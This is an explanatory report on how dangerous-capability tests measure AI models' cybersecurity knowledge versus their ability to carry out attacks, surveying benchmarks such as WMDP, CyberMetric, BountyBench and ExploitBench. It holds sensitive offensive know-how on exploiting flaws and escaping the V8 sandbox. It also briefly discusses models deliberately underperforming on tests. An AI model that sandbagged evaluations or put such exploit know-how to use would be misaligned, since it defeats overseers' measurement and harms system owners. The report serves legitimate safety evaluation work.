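# Knowing an attack and carrying it out: what tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure

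## What dangerous-capability tests measure, and why knowing differs from doing

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. They mostly concern biology, chemistry and computer security, and they come in two broad forms. Knowledge tests grade what the model says, usually in reply to multiple-choice or short-answer questions, while execution tests grade what happens in a running system after the model acts on it. A model can do well on a knowledge test and badly on an execution test about the same subject.

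If someone asks a current model about CVE-2017-0144, the public catalogue number for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm used to spread in 2017, the model will very likely explain correctly which part of Windows is at fault, what an attacker gains, and which Microsoft update removed the problem. If the same person then connects the model to a Windows machine that has had the update for years and tells it to break in through that flaw, the attempt will fail. The explanation is still correct, but the machine no longer has the flaw. The model would get full marks on a knowledge test of this attack but none on an execution test.

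That example is invented, but a published trial comes close to it. *PentestMCP* (2025) describes a toolkit that lets models operate standard security-testing programs. In the trial, four models were tested on a machine that still had this flaw. Grok 4 identified the flaw correctly but could not find working attack code for it. Two of the other models did both.

### Who runs the tests, and what for

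Developers test their own models before release. Several have committed to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. They need a way to tell when a model has reached it.

Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines advanced models from several companies before and after release. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI described this work as an early warning system and noted that it is not a regulator and does not declare any system safe. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them.

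Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The two institutes sometimes work together, as they did on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of further voluntary hacking tests, but an official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*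 (2026).

Private firms build many of the tests. One firm, Irregular, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Another, Scale AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the American centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) abbreviates as CAISSI.

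### Flaws, exploits and patches

Computer security offers the clearest comparison between knowledge and execution, because a machine can often check whether an attack worked. The vocabulary is small.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. For example, a website might send visitors any file they name without checking whether they are allowed to see it. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that uses a vulnerability to get a result the attacker wants. Here, it could be a request naming the file of customer records. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case by adding the check. A system can also be vulnerable without any bad code, such as a database that still has its factory password.

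A known flaw, or n-day, is a vulnerability that somebody has publicly disclosed, usually with a patch available. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one the software's maintainers do not yet know about. A patch protects only the people who install it. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier recalls that the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, one of the costliest on record, came through a publicised flaw that the company had not yet patched.

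Patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. In a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model receives the public patch for a flaw in Mozilla's browser code and has to make the unpatched version crash. Anthropic considers causing such a crash one of the hardest steps in developing an exploit, though the crash alone is not yet an exploit.

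### From a description to a result

In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 360 complete runs in which AI systems tried to exploit known flaws, and sorted the failures into nine causes. Two concern knowledge of the flaw and its application to the target, and the other seven concern planning, tools and verification. The study used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which are well behind current models, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. Its list of causes is still a good guide to what carrying out an attack requires beyond a description of it.

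An attacker first has to identify the services a target runs, work out their versions and decide whether any known flaws apply. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* treats this as a separate skill from finding new flaws and from exploiting them. Many tests skip this step by naming the flaw in advance or guaranteeing that the target has one, a practice that Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a "presumption of guilt" in *PACEbench*. Their benchmark includes networks that mix vulnerable machines with fully patched copies of ordinary programs such as WordPress, and the model is not told how many machines are vulnerable.

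The attack must then fit the target machine. One installation may require a login that another does not, and a change of version or settings can make a published method useless. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that targeted the right part of the right program but kept sending it malformed requests. An agent can also misjudge which tools it has. One wrote a command that relied on a small utility its machine did not have.

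Attempts often fail, even for human attackers, so success depends heavily on how the attacker responds to failure. One agent in the same study repeated an edit to a script despite an explicit system message not to repeat it. Another ran into connection timeouts, started testing the connection, and never returned to the attack.

Real intrusions require many such steps in sequence, and small failure rates compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure ends the attempt, an attack of 32 steps (the length of The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks) succeeds with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. If the attacker gets a second, independent try at every step, the probability rises to about 92%. This estimate is rough, because a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, but it shows why recovering from errors matters so much in a long attack.

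Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that performed well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in sequence or repair damage from their own earlier actions. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain such tasks into full operations.

Finally, someone has to check that the result is real. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of AI-generated demonstrations of known flaws, describes a program meant to trigger a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program crashed both the vulnerable version and the patched one, because it had caused a different error that would crash any version. Anthropic guards against this by running each attempt on both versions and counting it only if the vulnerable version crashes and the patched one doesn't. Outside a test, an attacker who mistakes the wrong crash for success will base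 the next step on a flaw they haven't triggered.

### Knowledge, skill and what texts leave out

Working capability is the ability to produce a result in a live environment, as distinct from describing how to do so. Irregular similarly defines a capability as the ability to apply knowledge and know-how to a goal, and aims to measure that rather than knowledge alone.

Knowing an attack and carrying it out are harder to separate in a test than in theory. An agent may fail an execution test because it lacks knowledge. In one run that Yu and colleagues audited, the agent mistook a flaw in Zabbix, a monitoring program, for a flaw in phpMyAdmin, a database tool, and spent its effort looking for the wrong software. An agent may also fail because it has a poor scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it affects scores independently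 of the model. AISI warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that tests without a well-fitted scaffold may understate what a model can do. A failed execution test is therefore weaker evidence than a verified success.

The gap between knowing an attack and carrying it out can be small when the target has a well-known, unpatched flaw, because good recall can be most of what an attacker needs. Schneier relays an account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacking a simulation of the Equifax network, in which the model immediately recognised the publicised flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up.

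Written instructions also leave out what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do things that people cannot fully put into words. A laboratory protocol gives quantities and times, but a beginner may still not recognise contamination in a dish. AISI notes that non-experts might struggle to follow a protocol from text alone, and has built tests in which the model must answer the kind of question a novice would ask, with a picture attached.

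Security work also involves tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which leads are dead ends, but the model can practise this work itself by entering a command, reading the error and trying again. In most laboratory work, a person does the handling, so the evaluator has to find out whether the model's advice works when that person follows it. Uplift trials test this by comparing people who have AI help with people who do not.

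### From conversations to simulated networks

As models improved, AISI moved its security tests from chat-based probing in 2023 to security puzzles and then to multi-step simulated attacks, as it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In the early work, the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, and its specialists compared a model's performance on each with an expert's. AISI acknowledged that the findings relied on the specialists' judgement, and there was no comparison with people working unaided. AISI was also writing question sets for models, which it described as broad but shallow. Its security team mostly skipped these. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) recalls that the team went straight to puzzles, while experts continued to probe models by hand. Conversation with models remained part of the programme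 because an expert can try things for which no automatic test yet exists.

The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained problems that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A computer can grade a flag by matching text, which helped because AISI often had only a short time with a model before its release. Public CTFs come with records of how human players performed, but also with published solutions, which may end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. For its first published round, in May 2024, AISI therefore used 10 privately written challenges alongside 95 public ones meant for school and university students. The models could use a command line, edit files and run their own programs, so the grade depended on what they did with these tools.

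Ghanem lists what capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) left out. The score shows only whether a flag was found, not how close a failed attempt came. The typical target was a Linux server in a flat network, where every machine could connect to every other. There were few false trails and rarely any monitoring. Much of the patient reconnaissance that real attacks involve was missing because human players find it boring. Ghanem thought this reconnaissance was especially worth measuring in models.

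AISI addressed this with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete many linked steps. Ghanem's design called for several operating systems, firewalls between machines and defensive tools that could detect an intruder. Suitable ready-made ranges were hard to find. Ghanem thought this was partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real systems.

The ranges in use have been easier than that design. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes them as small, undefended networks where the model already has access at the start. The model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive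 to construct, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI has also had models search a staging copy of its own research platform for any real mistakes its engineers had made.

The kinds of test now in use leave different parts of the work to the model.

| Kind of test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Questions, multiple-choice or open | An answer that agrees with the key or satisfies the grader | Whether the model can act on the answer |
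| Expert probing | A conversation with a specialist, who follows up on whatever looks worrying | The specialist's judgement | Whether the advice works; exact comparison between models |
| Capture-the-flag task | Tools and a small system with a flaw put there on purpose | Retrieval of the hidden string | Choosing a target, long chains of steps, avoiding detection |
| Known-flaw task | Tools and real software in an old version, often with the flaw's CVE number | Proof of the effect, such as the contents of a protected file | Patched targets; often also whether the model remembered a published solution |
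| Cyber range | Tools and a foothold in a simulated network | Number of steps completed, or the final objective | Getting in; in most ranges so far, human defenders and the cost of raising an alarm |
| Test on a current system | Tools and up-to-date software, or a staging copy of a real service, with no planted flaw | A real flaw that the evaluators can confirm, or a working exploit | Often the response of live defenders; a failure may only mean there was little to find |
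| Uplift trial | Questions from people attempting a task, whom the evaluators compare with a group lacking AI help | Better or faster work by the group with AI | Users unlike the participants, and models released since the trial |

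## Question-and-answer tests of security knowledge

Most tests of security knowledge are multiple-choice exams. The model chooses from four possible answers to each question, and a program checks its choice against an answer key. Random guessing scores about 25%. An easy question might be which port encrypted web traffic uses by default, and a hard one might be what a given fragment of machine code does. These tests need no simulated network, cost little to run, and give every model the same questions.

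### Building and grading the tests

Amazon and Meta both use parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to check their models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, including 2,225 in the security part, WMDP-Cyber. The public release has 3,668 questions in total, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

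Academics and consultants built WMDP-Cyber by working out how a model might help an attacker at each stage of an intrusion, then writing questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. About two-thirds of the questions concern finding flaws and preparing attacks on them, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest part of the work. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker finds out what a target is running.

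The questions cover preliminary and neighbouring knowledge rather than dangerous information, because the team did not want the published test to serve as a manual. The team assumed that a model with this knowledge probably has the dangerous knowledge too. It tested this assumption only in biology, where two models scored about as well on 122 withheld questions as on the published ones.

Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) built *CyberMetric* by having GPT-3.5 write questions from more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. Other models and human experts then filtered the questions, with the experts spending over 200 hours on the work. They found questions with two right answers, questions about a table the reader could not see, and outdated answers, such as the name of the most widely used web server. The full set has 10,000 questions, of which the team estimates 2–3%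 are still faulty. Experts checked every question in the smaller sets of 80 and 500. Only a tenth of the full set concerns penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Much of the rest covers cryptography, compliance, disaster recovery and official guidelines.

SecEval, from 2023, has over 2,000 questions in nine areas, including software security, cryptography and penetration testing. Its makers used a language model to generate questions from textbooks and technical documents, as Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer note in *CyberCertBench* (2026).

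For their own test, published in April 2026, Keppler and colleagues collected 437 questions for professional certificates from websites where candidates share exam material. The questions cover Cisco networking, security products made by Fortinet, and the protection of industrial control systems. The team removed duplicates and checked the answer keys by hand. Where a question has several correct options, the model must pick all of them and nothing else. The comparison with people is rough because no one sat the test, and the team used 80%, a typical pass mark for such certificates, as the standard of a competent professional. Candidates tend to share the questions they found difficult or surprising, so the sample is not a typical exam. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, since they were on public websites.

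### Recent scores

Tests of general security knowledge have little left to measure. GPT-4o scored 96% on the 80-question version of CyberMetric in 2024, and Keppler and colleagues found that leading models scored at or near 100%.

The larger version has also stopped separating strong models from weak ones. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the first 4,500 questions of this version, and all five scored between 87% and 89%. GPT-5 scored lowest, a point below Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Their scores on SecEval were also close, at 70% for GPT-5 and 71% for Qwen3-32B. Yet GPT-5 solved 28% of the puzzles in Cybench, a collection from professional-level hacking competitions, while Qwen3-32B solved 10%. Scores can level off below 100% because of mistakes in the answer key as well as gaps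 in the models' knowledge, and the scores alone don't show which is responsible.

People find these questions much harder. Tihanyi and colleagues gave the 80-question set to 30 volunteers, who had to answer from memory. Those with security experience averaged 72%, and the best scored 89%. Beginners averaged 47%, not counting two whom the team disqualified for secretly using GPT-3.5. Those two scored 88% and 84%, about as high as the best experts' scores, but using GPT-3.5 had not made them able to do an expert's work.

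Models still struggle with specialised questions. In CyberCertBench, the top models passed the Cisco questions, but only one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed those on a formal standard for industrial systems, with 81%. None came close to passing the questions on Fortinet's products, where the best score was 62.4%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The questions concern running the products rather than attacking them.

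WMDP-Cyber scores have risen too, though the published ones are mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two such models scored 43% and 46% in the original study. Four later ones scored between 61% and 71% in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

### The same models on knowledge and practice

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026), a September review of AI for police work on cybercrime, quotes success rates of 70–89% on theoretical knowledge and 20–40% in complex, multistep scenarios. Both figures come from CAIBench, but the 20–40% figure is not a success rate in the ordinary sense.

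Sanz-Gómez and colleagues staged matches between pairs of AI teams. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had 20 minutes to attack the other's copies while repairing its own. The 20–40% is the share of ten machines on which a team beat its opponent. GPT-5, for example, won on four machines, lost on two and tied on four against alias1, a model from Alias Robotics, the company that ran the study. This share depends on the opponent. If two equally good teams tie on half the machines, each wins a quarter of them, whether both teams are strong or weak. The match records show few successful attacks, but the percentage doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. The first figure also simplifies the data, since the knowledge scores in the study's table go down to 61%.

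In a better comparison from the study, Alias1 scored 89% on CyberMetric, 31% on Cybench and 50% on a set of cyber ranges, while GPT-5 scored 87%, 28% and 60%. Even here, the difference between two percentages means little, because whoever builds a test decides how hard it is. For example, GPT-5 scored 61% on questions about sorting known flaws into standard categories, only one point above its score on the cyber ranges.

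A more informative check is whether models that know more about security can also do more. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared that model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on a pool of public security questions but no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

Transcripts of six challenges suggest why the score was flat. Nova Premier solved one that needed only basic tools. In the other five, it described a sound approach but stopped before the final code or calculation, once because Amazon's content filter cut it off. Krishna and colleagues think safety training probably explains most of the other stops. That may be right, but a model that lacked the skill to finish would produce much the same transcript. The flat score therefore reflects both Nova Premier's ability and Amazon's restrictions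 on it.

Meta tested its Code World Model, which writes and reasons about code, alongside three other open-weight models. The practical tests were Cybench, ten machines from Hack The Box (a website where people practise breaking into systems), and a private set of exploit-writing tasks. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each practical task, and one success counted as solving it.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Private exploit tasks solved (of 12) | Average share of Hack The Box steps completed |
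|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 1 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 2 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 1 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 2 | 41.9% |

The model with the highest knowledge score solved the fewest Cybench tasks, and the one with the lowest solved the most. Those two counts differed by four tasks, which could easily be chance. The score for gpt-oss-120b may also understate its ability, because the model sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a task, which Meta calls a "soft refusal".

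On the Hack The Box test, by contrast, the share of steps the models completed followed their knowledge scores almost exactly, though none of them took over any of the ten machines. Each model was told in advance what kinds of flaw were present, and whenever it failed a step it received the correct result and moved on to the next, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but the results fit the idea that knowledge helps most when someone else guides the attack.

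All these models are from 2025, and practical ability has improved quickly since then, so these studies can't show how large the gap is in current models.

### How much work an answer leaves

A correct answer about a flaw may leave an attacker with nearly all the work still to do, or almost none. In *CyberDualEval*, published in November, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much work remains. They took 430 vulnerable programs, mostly with real, publicly known flaws, and made three separate requests about each: to find and explain a flaw, to produce a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to produce a working exploit.

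Three security experts then rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale, based on how much an attacker who had it would still need to do.

| Score | What a minimal proof of concept achieves | Who could turn it into an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It shows that the flaw is reachable, for example by crashing the program | An expert exploit developer, after major new research |
| 2 | It gives the attacker some control, but too little for an attack | A seasoned vulnerability researcher |
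| 3 | It gives strong control that still needs fitting to the target | An experienced offensive security engineer |
| 4 | It does the harm already, or needs only a trivial change such as a different file name | A competent engineer, or even someone with basic skills |

Of the 430 requests, 193 scored 4 and 99 scored 1. So for nearly half of these flaws, a bare demonstration is already most of an attack. The individual scores are rough, since two experts gave the same score only 53% of the time, but they agreed 82% of the time on whether a request fell in the lower or upper half of the scale. Each score rates the request, assuming a correct, minimal reply, rather than what a particular model wrote.

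To check the scale, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked for full exploits. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with this help and 15 without it. At level 3 the help mattered less, raising its successes from 14 to 17 of 24. For MiMo V2.6 Pro, the help raised successes from 21 to 26 at level 4 and from 11 to 18 at level 3. The team saw the effect jump between levels 2 and 3 and drew its main line between safe and risky requests there. Even without the proofs of concept, both models often wrote a working exploit from a description of the flaw and the program's source code, though they were attacking vulnerable software, not a patched system.

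The main comparison covered ten models. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and they succeeded on 59–64% of the risky requests whose results the team could verify. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including low-risk ones, and so scored zero on risky tasks.

A score of zero on the risky requests reflects the companies' filters far more than the models' abilities. Of 5,614 refusals by closed models, all but 28 came from a provider's filter or an automatic switch to another model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on risky requests, while the older Opus 4.8 succeeded on 22% of them. But on the safe requests that each model accepted, Opus 5.5 succeeded 78% of the time and Opus 4.8 60%, so Opus 5.5 is probably the more capable attacker.

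### What a pass or a failure shows

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

Suppose that 10 of 100 models could carry out a serious attack. All 10 pass a knowledge test, but so do 81 of the other 90. Of the 91 models that pass, 10 are capable, so passing raises the probability that a model is capable only from 10% to about 11%. All nine models that fail are incapable, so failing rules the capability out.

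The second result depends on every capable model passing. If some of them fail, the probability that a failing model is capable is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)f)

where p is the probability before the test, m is the share of capable models that fail and f is the share of incapable models that fail. With p and f both at 10%, as in the example, the outcome changes quickly as m grows.

| Capable models that fail (illustrative) | Probability of capability after a failure | Probability of capability after a pass |
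|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 9.0% |

At 10% the test gives no information about capability. At 20% a failure makes it more likely that the model is capable, because refusals and poor prompts cause failures among capable models more often than ignorance does among incapable ones. Easy tests are especially prone to this problem, because when nearly every model knows the answers, a low score is more likely to come from something other than ignorance.

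Poor prompting does produce such scores. In the CyberMetric study, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 36% on the full set, while the version further trained to follow instructions scored 71%. That extra training mainly affects how a model responds to requests, so the first version's score probably greatly understates its knowledge. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Ignorance can't explain a score that low, and most likely the grading program could not read the model's answers.

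The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Sleeba C and Nath asked a DeepSeek model whether to switch off a computer that may have ransomware, wording the question five different ways. Three replies advised switching it off and two advised against it.

Refusals are easier to deal with in a multiple-choice test than in a practical one. Li and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not count as a wrong answer. An outside tester who sees only the text of a commercial model's replies can't always do this.

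A developer can also remove knowledge from a model on purpose. The same team built an unlearning method that cut one model's WMDP-Cyber score from 43% to 25%, the level of guessing. Someone who downloads an open-weight model could still train the knowledge back in, so a failing score for such a model applies only to the version the developer released.

Deliberate underperformance by the model itself is harder to detect. A model that knew the answers and always avoided them would reveal this by scoring well below 25%, but one that answered at random would score like a model that didn't know them. If testers suspect a model of underperforming deliberately and have access to its internal activity, they could try training a simple classifier to read the right answers from it. Li and colleagues did this with their unlearned models, and the classifier did only slightly better than chance, which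 suggests that the knowledge was not merely hidden.

Even when it isn't deliberate, a model's failure to answer from memory is weak evidence of how it would do as an agent that can look things up. A model that fails the Fortinet questions may do much better with the product manual open, just as two beginners did much better on CyberMetric with help from GPT-3.5.

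## Turning a known flaw into a working attack

Execution tests on known flaws start by giving the model a public description of the flaw, and sometimes the patch or an input that crashes the program, so the model already has some of the knowledge it needs.

An early test of this kind made the news in April 2024. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 exploited most of a small set of known flaws when it had their public descriptions, but hardly any without them. Later tests, which use harder targets and finer grading, suggest that how much a description helps depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

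### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

Fang and colleagues chose 15 flaws in open-source software, most of them in websites and web tools. They used 91 lines of code to connect GPT-4 to a browser, a web search, a command line and a file editor. When given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) within five attempts each, and a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models exploited none, and two widely used security scanners didn't find any. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

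Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of them. This suggests that the descriptions gave GPT-4 more than the identity of the flaw, though five cases are very few, and GPT-4 may have had little of its run left by the time it found the flaw.

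Rohlf (2024), a critic from the security field, suggests in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that giving the agent a flaw's description may in effect have given it a finished exploit to copy, because the agent could search the web. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, and the US National Vulnerability Database links to each one from its entry on the flaw. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web search, the model failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

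Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have learned about those flaws in training, but the agent could still have looked them up. Fang's team kept their prompt private for ethical reasons, and Rohlf objected that they had released no code or outputs either, so outsiders couldn't check what the agent had looked up. Rohlf's explanation is plausible but unproven, since it rests on what the agent could have done and on a single trial.

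Rohlf went further and saw little evidence that AI models could exploit complex flaws at all. That was a fair reading in April 2024, but results from 2026 have made it outdated. The criticism of the test's design is still relevant. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, for example, the model has no internet access, and the testers remove the developers' own test for the flaw from each patch because it could show how to trigger the flaw.

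### When the description is most of the attack

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) varied the information in smaller steps. They rebuilt 25 real systems containing 40 flaws, for which companies had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485. In the Detect task, the agent receives the code and must find and exploit a flaw. In the Exploit task, it also receives the finder's report, which normally includes steps for reproducing the problem. The researchers also tried two levels in between, first naming only the general category of weakness and then adding the report's title. In the third task, Patch, the agent must repair the flaw.

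The agents did better with more information. One built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 5% of the Detect tasks and 67.5% of the Exploit tasks, with three attempts at each task. Two agents using OpenAI's coding software had the best repair rate, 90%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are out of date, but the effect of extra information is similar to what Fang and colleagues found.

In one of these systems, a customer could delete another customer's project because the program didn't check who owned it. Someone who knows the check is missing has little left to work out. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) describe exploiting a web flaw as essentially a single step that either achieves its effect or doesn't. This fits the ratings by Saebo and colleagues, who rated a bare demonstration as already most of the attack for nearly half of the flaws.

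Errors in how a program handles its memory are usually harder to exploit. Such an error may give the attacker only slight influence over the program, and modern browsers and operating systems have several protections meant to contain it. An attacker with a full description of the error still has to get past those protections.

### The five tiers of ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets in exploiting errors of this kind. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. V8 is a difficult target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

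The model receives the engine's source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, but not a finished demonstration of it. It can rebuild the engine, run it and study it with standard tools. V8 runs with its usual protections switched on. The most important is the V8 sandbox, which separates the memory that web programs use from the rest of the engine's memory, so that an error inside the sandbox does less damage.

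The test divides exploitation into 16 abilities, grouped in five tiers from reaching the faulty code (tier 5) to running code of the attacker's choice (tier 1). A program does all the grading, with no human or AI judge. At the lower tiers, it compares how the vulnerable and patched versions respond to the same input. At the higher tiers, it sets challenges with random answers, such as reading a secret number from a part of memory that the model shouldn't be able to reach. It runs each submission three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed, so a copied memory address or a lucky crash doesn't earn credit at the higher tiers.

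Each model has three runs at each flaw, and its result combines the best of the three. A run lasts up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns rather than time or spending because some companies' models respond much more slowly than others and prices differ widely.

The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. Each number is the count of flaws on which the model showed at least one of the abilities in question.

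| Tier | What the model had to do | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by crashing only the vulnerable version | 27 | 37 |
| 3 | Gain some control over memory inside the sandbox | 13 | 35 |
| 2 | Gain access to memory outside the sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | Take control of what the engine executes next | 1 | 18 |
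| 1 | Run code of the attacker's choice | 0 | 18 |

Every model reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 reached it for all of them. This step mostly requires reading, because the patch shows which lines are at fault. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest models tested, reached the faulty code for 40 flaws but triggered only five of them and got no further.

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws. To trigger a flaw, the model has to work out which input triggers the bug in the faulty lines, although some patches include a test that gives away part of the answer. The count may be slightly too low because some of the flaws are in V8's compilers, which turn web programs into faster machine code. These flaws can make the engine produce wrong code without crashing, and the automatic checks at this tier mostly miss that.

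GPT-5.5 turned the error into something it could control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws, but got outside the sandbox on only two. This is the steepest drop in its results, and it comes where the patch stops helping, because the patch explains one mistake in V8 and the sandbox is a separate protection. Getting past the sandbox takes general skill in building exploits, applied to a particular version of the engine.

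On one of the two remaining flaws, GPT-5.5 took control of what the engine would execute next but failed to run its own code. It succeeded on the same flaw when Lee and Brumley replaced their plain scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's coding software. A scaffold can therefore matter at the end of an attack, though here it made a difference on only one flaw.

Lee and Brumley doubt that the public models ran out of turns, because many runs stalled with much of the budget left. To test whether the models were giving up too easily, they added messages urging them to keep going or submit what they had. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but got outside it on only one, no more than before. The same messages made Gemini 3.1 Pro do worse, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

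Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws under the same conditions, so 300 turns can be enough. It usually needed between 110 and 200 turns for the flaws it fully exploited. Lee and Brumley write that the model met no boundary in the tiers, but that is true only for the 21 flaws on which it had already left the sandbox. It had gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and got out on only 21 of them, so the sandbox was its largest obstacle too.

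The two accounts of who ran these tests differ. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied free use of its models but took no part in the measurements. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Grading was automatic, so this probably didn't change the result much, but the test was less independent than Lee and Brumley's paper suggests. Cheng and colleagues also give a higher count for Mythos Preview, 21 flaws, because they include the runs with added encouragement.

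Public models soon caught up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI suspected contamination and also tested the model on a newer set of flaws.

### Recall, reliability and real use

All 41 flaws are public, and people have written about how to exploit them, so a model might remember a published exploit. Lee and Brumley found that models instead relied on general techniques for the type of flaw, much as a human specialist would. In the transcripts of successful runs, the models read the patch, worked out which assumption in the code had failed, and built their attack from there, without reproducing a known exploit word for word.

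The grading only partly supports this. Changing the memory layout defeats an exploit that contains fixed addresses copied from an article. But a well-written public exploit would work out the addresses as it ran, so a model that remembered it could still pass. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they haven't ruled out memorisation in every case.

In one case, Mythos Preview went beyond what had been published. The public exploits for a flaw worked only some of the time, and the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. According to Lee, there was no public information about exploiting the flaw this way.

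This finding affects what should count as "knowledge" when we compare it with working capability. A model that draws on general techniques is also using knowledge, but a question about the particular flaw would not test it. Two models could describe the same V8 flaw equally well, while only one could apply the techniques needed to escape the sandbox.

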